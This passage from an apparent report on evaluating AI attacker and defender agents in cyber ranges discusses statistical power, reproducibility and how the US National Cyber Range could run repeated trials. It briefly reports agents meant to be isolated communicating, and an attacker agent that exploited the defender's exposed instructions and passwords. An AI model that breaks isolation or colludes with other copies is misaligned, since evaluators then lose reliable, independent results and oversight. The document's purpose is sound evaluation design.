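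Commercial interests are a further reason for caution. Several of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, which makes alias2-mini and the agents' software, and others work for CYBER RANGES. The *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* paper declares no competing interests. Its summary highlights that alias2-mini detected the attacker ten times faster than Opus on the company network. Later in that session, however, alias2-mini locked itself out, and the attacker compromised as many machines as in the better of the two undefended sessions. Outsiders also can't repeat the tests, because the scenarios are not public.

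### An opponent that stays the same

A human blue team learns from each attack, gets tired and can defend only one network at a time. An AI defender can start every run from the same state, with the same model, instructions and tools, and twenty copies of it can defend twenty copies of the range at once. AI defenders are also cheap to run. On MHBench, the single defender that controlled all the machines cost between $1.31 and $6.41 per session.

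Repeatable scenarios make a controlled experiment possible. Suppose an attacker always succeeds on an undefended network and succeeds half the time against a certain defender. With ten runs with the defender and ten without, Fisher's exact test would detect the difference about 62% of the time. With twenty of each, it would do so 99% of the time. Evaluators should give every run the same time limit and choose at random which runs get a defender.

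However, the result applies only to that pairing. *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (Rice, Park and Kwasinski, 2026) examined a popular simulator in which trained programs defend a network and lose points for damage. One well-known defender, KEEP, lost about 187 points per game against the standard attacker and 1,116 against a more aggressive one. Evaluators therefore have to specify the opponent as precisely as other test conditions, such as the token budget. A model that runs on the range's own computers has an advantage here because no outside company can change it halfway through a series.

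The defender also adds randomness. Rice and colleagues attribute 89% of the variation between KEEP's games against the standard attacker to KEEP's own random choices. KEEP is not a language model, so the figure may not hold for language models, though they also choose at random. Evaluators should therefore let the defender make new choices in every run. Replaying one recorded defence twenty times would only show how the attacker does against that one set of moves.

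The attacking and defending agents also need to be kept apart. In an early session, they shared a computer, where the attacker found the defender's instructions, including the administrator passwords, and used them to get past all the defences. The researchers then moved the agents to separate machines.

A scripted opponent avoids most of the randomness but is less realistic. *BlueSTAR* (2026) tested an AI defender three times against each of four attacks and got almost identical scores, but its attacker, unlike a real intruder, didn't adjust to what the defender did.

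Finally, an AI defender may be better or worse than the staff who would face a real attack. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) compared its automated defenders with five people experienced in log analysis, three of whom faced one type of attacker and two another. Five people are far too few to show how the average professional compares, but the idea is good. With more people, a range team could choose one AI defender that is weaker than its human teams and one that is stronger. An attacker that beats both would probably beat the people as well.

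### What 23 matches can settle

In an earlier study, *Cybersecurity AI*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) ran 23 matches between two AI teams to try to find out whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. Each team had an identical vulnerable machine to defend and 15 minutes to break into the other's. All the agents used Claude Sonnet 4.

| Result | Teams out of 46 |
|---|---|
| Broke into the other machine | 13 |
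| Fixed at least one vulnerability | 25 |
| Fixed one and kept services fully available | 11 |
| Did both and kept the opponent out | 7 |

The difference between 25 and 13 is statistically significant (p = 0.02). The differences between 13 and the two stricter measures of defence are not, which Balassone and colleagues take to mean that attack and defence are nearly equal.

The data don't support a claim that strong. The 95% interval for the difference between 13 and 11 successes runs from 14 percentage points in favour of defence to 22 in favour of attack. Reliably detecting a true gap of this size would take about 800 matches, by the same formula that gave 42 runs per model for The Last Ones. Detecting a true gap as large as that between 13 and 7 would take about 80.

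The 46 results are not independent either, because the two teams in a match faced the same machine. They had the same result for fixing vulnerabilities in 16 of the 23 matches, compared with about 12 expected by chance. When each match is treated as one observation, the difference between fixing vulnerabilities and breaking in is still significant (p-value of about 0.03). So 23 matches were enough to establish a gap of 26 percentage points, but not to measure or rule out a small one.

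Even the large gap is hard to interpret, because the defending agent could log in to its machine as administrator while the attacking agent got only an address. The defender may have had the easier job. People also sometimes had to redirect the agents. Nobody can extend the series, because the platform closed in June 2025. As in the later work, the agents ran on Alias Robotics' software, and the paper ends with a recommendation that defenders adopt it.

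### The case for building by hand

A generated network contains only the kinds of weakness that its generator can handle. RangeFactory's networks consist of Linux containers with publicly known vulnerabilities, always three in a row. They have no cloud accounts and no Windows domain, which most companies use to manage their users and computers. By contrast, the network in *AEGIS* (2026), from a large cyber defence exercise called CIDeX 2025, had 30 Windows workstations and 7 Windows servers but only 4 Linux servers.

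The difference affects what an attacker does. On the hand-built company network in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, an attacker facing no defender used default and reused passwords, then took over the company's monitoring tools, without exploiting any software vulnerabilities. A benchmark that consists of chained software vulnerabilities would not include this kind of attack.

Realistic detail also allows for surprises. When the Opus defender changed all the domain passwords on that network, it left the factory password on the monitoring system. The attacker logged in there and read the new passwords from the defender's commands in the logs. A scenario template probably wouldn't have provided for this mistake, which was possible only because the network had a working monitoring system that recorded those commands.

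Human designers may also know how a particular adversary works. *Synthetic APTs* tried to supply this knowledge by instructing the attackers with profiles of five real hacking groups linked to the Russian, Chinese and North Korean states. On the enterprise network, 55–80% of the techniques the attackers used matched their assigned group's public record. But in eight of the ten sessions on that network, they took control of the defenders' own management tool, which no profile had suggested. Instructions therefore only partly shape an agent's behaviour. Intelligence staff who know what an adversary usually looks for, and how it gets in, can design the network around that. They may also know things that no public record contains.

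Hand-built networks can also be run repeatedly. SpecterOps' *Cyber Ranges for AI*, a sales page from the firm that helped build Zero Energy, offers custom scenarios and many copies running at the same time. The main difference is that a new scenario takes months of work to build by hand but half an hour of computing to generate, so each hand-built network should get more runs.

A range team could use generated networks to measure the effect of things like size and information, along with a few hand-built networks that resemble the systems it cares about. It could then run the same agents on both and compare the rankings. If the rankings agree, results on the generated networks are a reasonable guide to results on the hand-built ones. Four agents would hardly be enough for this, since two unrelated rankings of four agents match exactly by chance one time in 24.

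## The National Cyber Range: from booked events to continuous series

Armed forces already own ranges that could hold many copies of a hand-built network. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, started one of them, the US National Cyber Range, to run large numbers of tests quickly. Its staff have instead mostly built a custom network for each customer, run an event on it and wiped the machines. They have much of the equipment a trial series needs, but would have to use it differently.

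### What DARPA wanted

*The Future of Cyber Experimentation and Testing*, a set of 2009 slides by the project's manager, VanPutte, lists the faults of existing ranges. They could run only one test at a time, staff set up the machines by hand, and managers fixed the schedule months ahead. The new range would run several tests at once at different levels of secrecy. Software would assign thousands of machines to the tests, load stored configurations and quickly return everything to a clean state. According to Route Fifty's *DARPA builds Cyber Range to test security measures* (2010), VanPutte did not want to spend six months on a test and another three on the analysis.

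VanPutte also distinguished operational ranges, where testers check whether a nearly finished product meets its requirements, from research ranges, where they try out unproven ideas and revise their hypotheses as they go. The slides list rapid reset as a requirement only for research, which makes sense because a prospective buyer may need just one thorough test of a system.

### One event from start to finish

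The Pentagon's Test Resource Management Center took over the range in October 2012. According to the center's *National Cyber Range*, an event starts with a request from a customer, such as the office developing a new aircraft. The range's test directors and technical experts then meet with the customer several times to agree on the scope, computing resources and any special equipment. The meetings produce a test specification, and the event gets a slot in the schedule.

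The staff next set aside part of the range, build the network and connect any equipment the customer has brought. The range then goes "hot" and the event can begin. Sensors record the data the customer asked for. Afterwards the staff write a report and wipe every machine, leaving no trace of the network or the data. The data belong to the customer, who decides whether anyone else may see them.

The U.S. Army's *Performance Work Statement (PWS) for National Cyber Range Complex (NCRC)* (2017), a draft contract for running the range's sites, lists four documents that an event may require. A pre-event report outlines the approach, the schedule and the main risks. A detailed plan then sets out the goals, the measurements, the method of analysis and the intended network. A short summary and a full report follow the event, and the full report describes the network as the staff actually built it.

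Comparing the intended network with the actual one could catch a mistake like the unintended head start at Zero Energy, but only if somebody does it before the first run. The range has software for this. The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2017) mentions tools that verify the test environment, reduce human error and cut the time an event takes from weeks or months to hours or days. AFCEA, an association for military communications specialists, reports that staff could reconfigure the range between events in less than a day. These figures probably exclude time spent in planning meetings.

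### How many events the range held

The range hosted only seven large experiments in its one-year trial phase, according to *National cyber range rapidly emulates complex networks* (2012). The Office of the Secretary of Defense counts more than 140 events from fiscal years 2013 to 2016, including 58 in the final year.

Ferguson (2017), in *Addressing the Infrastructure Needs for Cybersecurity T&E*, gives a slightly lower figure of 55 events for that year on five test beds. That is 11 events per test bed, or one every 33 days. Ferguson's best-case plan for 2019 was 300 to 400 events on 32 test beds, or 9 to 13 per test bed. The planned increase, to roughly six times as many events, would therefore come almost entirely from adding test beds rather than from faster turnover.

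DARPA largely got the technology it wanted. The range could at first run four independent tests at different levels of secrecy, and after an upgrade in 2016 it could run eight, with up to about 250,000 virtual machines and other network nodes. Reconfiguration also became much faster. But the range never came close to running many tests in quick succession, at least in those years.

Most customers did not want repeated trials. Training took up 53% of the range's capacity in fiscal year 2016. In a presentation on lessons learned, the National Cyber Range (2016) team said that customers came for realistic networks, expertise and help with running events, and that the typical customer did not need ordinary computing power. A project office looking for weaknesses in its aircraft's network will usually learn more from one good red team than from thirty repetitions of the same attack.

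Custom events are expensive, though. The range's budget for fiscal year 2016 was $19.7 million, or about $340,000 per event. This overstates the cost of a typical event, because the money also paid for upkeep and new equipment. Still, the figure is about 2,000 times the median cost of a GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy, which was $168. Running a custom-built network only once would waste most of the money spent on it.

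### Repeated experiments on other ranges

Researchers have long used some ranges for repeated experiments. The University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute (ISI) helped run DETER, a testbed for studying worms, viruses and attacks that flood a network with traffic. DETER used Emulab, software from the University of Utah that builds a network from a written description. A second researcher can therefore build the same network and repeat an experiment. ISI later joined the National Cyber Range project and planned to apply what it had learned from DETER.

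An experiment on DETER showed that results can depend heavily on settings nobody chose deliberately. In *Emulation versus Simulation* (2006), Chertov, Fahmy and Shroff studied an attack that sends short bursts of traffic, timed to repeatedly slow other connections. They ran it on DETER, two other testbeds and a simulator, varying settings such as router buffer size. The testbeds and the simulator gave very different results, and the testbeds' default settings made it hard to get meaningful measurements, a kind of fault that would carry over to any copy of a range.

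The Swedish Defence Research Agency automated the attacks as well. Its tool SVED, which Holm and Sommestad presented in 2016, carries out a planned sequence of attacks and logs each one and any alarms from intrusion detectors. In a 2017 study, the two researchers followed a fixed procedure and used ready-made attack programs to try to break into 204 vulnerable machines. Eight of their 1,223 attempts succeeded. They concluded that such attacks were still too difficult for novices who could not adapt the programs.

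All eight successes came from the same attack program. If the researchers had left it out, they would have had no successes. The Wilson interval for the success rate is 0.3% to 1.3%, but it treats the attempts as independent. As with RangeFactory's 1,148 networks, the number of attempts overstates the amount of independent evidence.

The agency's later tool, Lore, also chooses the attacker's next action during the attack. That makes it more like an AI agent, but a fixed script is better for checking a range. If a script that should always work breaks into all 20 copies of the range, the copies are probably alike in everything the script depends on. If it fails on four of them, some of the variation between an AI agent's runs will come from the range.

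### Seven hundred hours

Suppose the National Cyber Range wanted to repeat AISI's test of two OpenAI models on Zero Energy, with twelve runs of each. If every run took its model's median time, 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra and 42.6 for GPT-6 Astra, the whole series would need

12 × 15.4 + 12 × 42.6 = 696 hours

or 29 days on one copy of the range. That is nearly as long as the 33 days that each test bed had per event in 2016. More copies shorten the series, and so does a faster reset:

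| Range copies | Runs on each copy | Total time with instant resets | Total time with one-day resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 29 days | 52 days |
| 4 | 6 | 7.3 days | 12.3 days |
| 12 | 2 | 2.4 days | 3.4 days |
| 24 | 1 | 1.8 days | 1.8 days |

A reset that takes a day is quick for a one-off event but slow for a series of trials, because a single copy of the range used to test GPT-6.2 Astra would take longer to reset than the model would take to attack it.

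Real series take longer than the times in the table, because slow runs are further from the median than fast ones. If both models' run times vary as much as estimated earlier for GPT-6.2 Astra, the average run is about 24% longer than the median. The series would then take about 860 hours, or 36 days, on one copy. The slowest of GPT-6 Astra's twelve runs would typically last about 125 hours, so the series would take at least five days even if each run had its own copy.

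A time limit would prevent this, but it would change what the test measures. With a limit of 100 hours, about one in ten of GPT-6 Astra's runs would count as a failure even if the agent would eventually have got in every time. The evaluators should therefore base the limit on something that matters to defenders, such as how long an intruder is likely to go unnoticed, rather than on the length of the booking.

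Even with its limit of eight simultaneous events, the range could in principle run a hundred copies of a 50-machine network by putting them all in one event. The copies would total 5,000 machines, or 2% of the 250,000 nodes the range could support by 2017. The range's architecture separates one event from another, but the staff would have to separate the copies within an event.

### What the operator would have to change

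The biggest change would be to keep a network after its first event. Operators could store a master copy and reuse it whenever a new model appears. The Pentagon's plans for 2017 already included more "persistent" environments for testing and training. Each new series should include some runs of an older model, because a change in that model's results would suggest that the test itself had changed.

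#### Resetting and freezing the network

Software should restore every machine from the master copy after each run, then check that the reset worked. People can't do this reliably by hand dozens of times. If 5% of resets leave something behind, such as a stolen password or an open connection, the chance of at least one bad reset among 23 is 69%. A simple check is to plant a harmless file on every machine before the reset and confirm afterwards that it is gone.

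The network, the model, its instructions and its tools all have to stay the same throughout a series. The U.S. Army's draft contract for the range would help, because it requires a board to approve changes to each site's design. But it also requires the contractor to keep the range up to date with the latest security changes, which is sensible for protecting the range but could affect the results if done in the middle of a series. Staff should install routine updates between series. If an urgent update is needed during a series, they should record which runs came before and after it.

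Even a frozen network can behave differently over time, because security certificates and trial licences expire. A website that worked in November may refuse connections in March. Setting the network's clock to the same date at the start of each run avoids this.

A model that runs on its developer's computers is harder to keep unchanged, and a network at the Top Secret level could not simply connect to a public AI service. The developer would have to install a fixed copy of the model inside the range, which is easier to arrange if the model's weights are public.

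#### Keeping the runs separate

Running copies of an agent in parallel saves time only if the copies can't help one another. In an OpenAI evaluation in July 2026, agents that were supposed to be isolated communicated, so their runs were not independent. If one of twelve agents finds a way in and shares it with the other eleven, the twelve successes provide little more evidence than one. The lower end of the Wilson interval would drop from 76% towards 21%, the value for a single success.

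*A Secure Architecture for the Range-Level Command and Control System*, by Rosenstein and Corvese, describes a control system they developed for DARPA's project. Rosenstein explains in accompanying slides that each experiment ran in its own container with its own resources, and that a switch controlled the physical connections between machines. Copies in a trial series need similar separation. Services that all the copies use, such as a log server, a store of software updates or a shared disk, are easy to overlook, but one agent could use them to leave a note for another.

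Operators can easily test whether the copies are separate by hiding a different secret in each one. If the agent in copy 4 submits the secret from copy 9, information has leaked. But the absence of such a submission doesn't prove that the copies are separate, because agents might share a useful technique without sharing the secret.

Copies can also affect one another without communicating. Virtual machines on the same physical computer compete for its processors, so a busy run can slow the others. Operators should limit how many copies share a computer and assign runs to computers at random.

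#### Running in random order

Running the trials in random order protects a comparison between models from changes that nobody notices. If the staff test one model in the first week and another in the second, and a repair between the weeks raises any agent's success rate by 20 percentage points, the second model will look 20 points better than it should. With random order, the repair will on average help both models equally.

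With twelve copies and two models, each copy could run both models once. The staff would randomly pick six copies to start with GPT-6 Astra, and the other six would start with GPT-6.2 Astra. An unusual fault in one copy would then affect one run of each model.

#### Planning before the first run

The range's staff already write a detailed plan for an event, covering the goals, measurements and analysis. For a trial series, the plan should also state the number of runs, the time limit, what counts as success and how broken runs will be treated. The operator should lock the plan before the first run and give a copy to someone outside the project.

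This matters more because the customer owns the data. If a company tests an agent with a true success rate of 30% in five series of ten runs and publishes only the best series, that series will show a success rate of about 47% on average. Even when the results are secret, the operator could keep a list of every series so that officials can ask for the missing ones.

Booked events also bias the results because they end on a fixed date. If the staff start as many runs as they can and discard the one in progress at the end, they will tend to lose a slow one, since a long run is more likely than a short one to be under way at any given moment. In a long booking, with the spread of times assumed above, the GPT-6 Astra run that the deadline cuts off would have lasted about 81 hours on average, compared with 53 for all its runs. The staff should book enough time for the planned number of runs and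 let the last one finish.

A broken run should count as missing only if the cause had nothing to do with the agent, following the principle from Zero Energy. Under the U.S. Army's draft contract, contractors investigate faults in a separate, unclassified copy of the system where possible. Technicians could then work out what broke without touching the copies that are still running.

#### Keeping the logs

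Wiping everything after an event protects secrets, but it can destroy the evidence. Before each reset, software should copy the logs to storage that the agent can't reach. The logs should include the agent's commands and written reasoning, the network traffic, the exact version of every component and the result of the reset check. All the clocks need to agree, because otherwise nobody can tell whether an alarm came before or after the action that supposedly caused it. Keeping the clocks in agreement was already one of DARPA's aims for the range.

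Some of these logs will be secret, so outsiders may never see them. The operator could still publish the number of runs, the outcome and time of each, and the rules for counting them.

### What the operator can't copy

Physical equipment is the most obvious limit. Customers can connect their own devices to the National Cyber Range, and its plans for 2017 included tests of aircraft electronics and industrial control systems. If there is only one real controller, the runs that use it must happen one at a time. Restoring a virtual machine also doesn't repair the device. An agent may have changed the software stored inside it, or worn out a valve by opening and closing it.

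Operators could make most of the runs on an imitation of the device and a few on the real one. Suppose an agent succeeds in 60% of runs on the imitation, and the staff make ten runs on the real device. If the agent's true success rate on the real device is only 20%, the chance of three or fewer successes is 88%. If the true rate is 60%, that chance is 5%. Ten runs are therefore enough to expose a very poor imitation, but not a slightly inaccurate one.

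Licences cause less dramatic problems. Twelve copies of a network with 40 Windows machines contain 480 machines, and the software's owners may charge for each one. Some programs will not run if they detect that they have been copied. Others have to contact a licence server, which becomes another service that all the copies share.

Skilled people are the hardest resource to increase. *Test and Evaluation Resources*, from the Pentagon's operational testing office (DOT&E), calls for more trained test staff and more cyber red teams. The office also wants more people who can integrate software and analyse data, so that testers can measure how well AI systems perform. It plans to study the effect of recent cuts to the testing workforce.

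A trial series needs fewer people per run than an exercise, since nobody has to play the attacker or rule on the results. But someone should watch for agents that go beyond their task, and someone has to read the logs. If reading one run's logs takes four hours, reading the logs from 24 runs takes 96 hours, whether the runs took a month on one copy or a few days on twelve. Running copies in parallel also gives each person on duty more agents to watch at once. Software can pick out suspicious actions, but people still have to interpret them.
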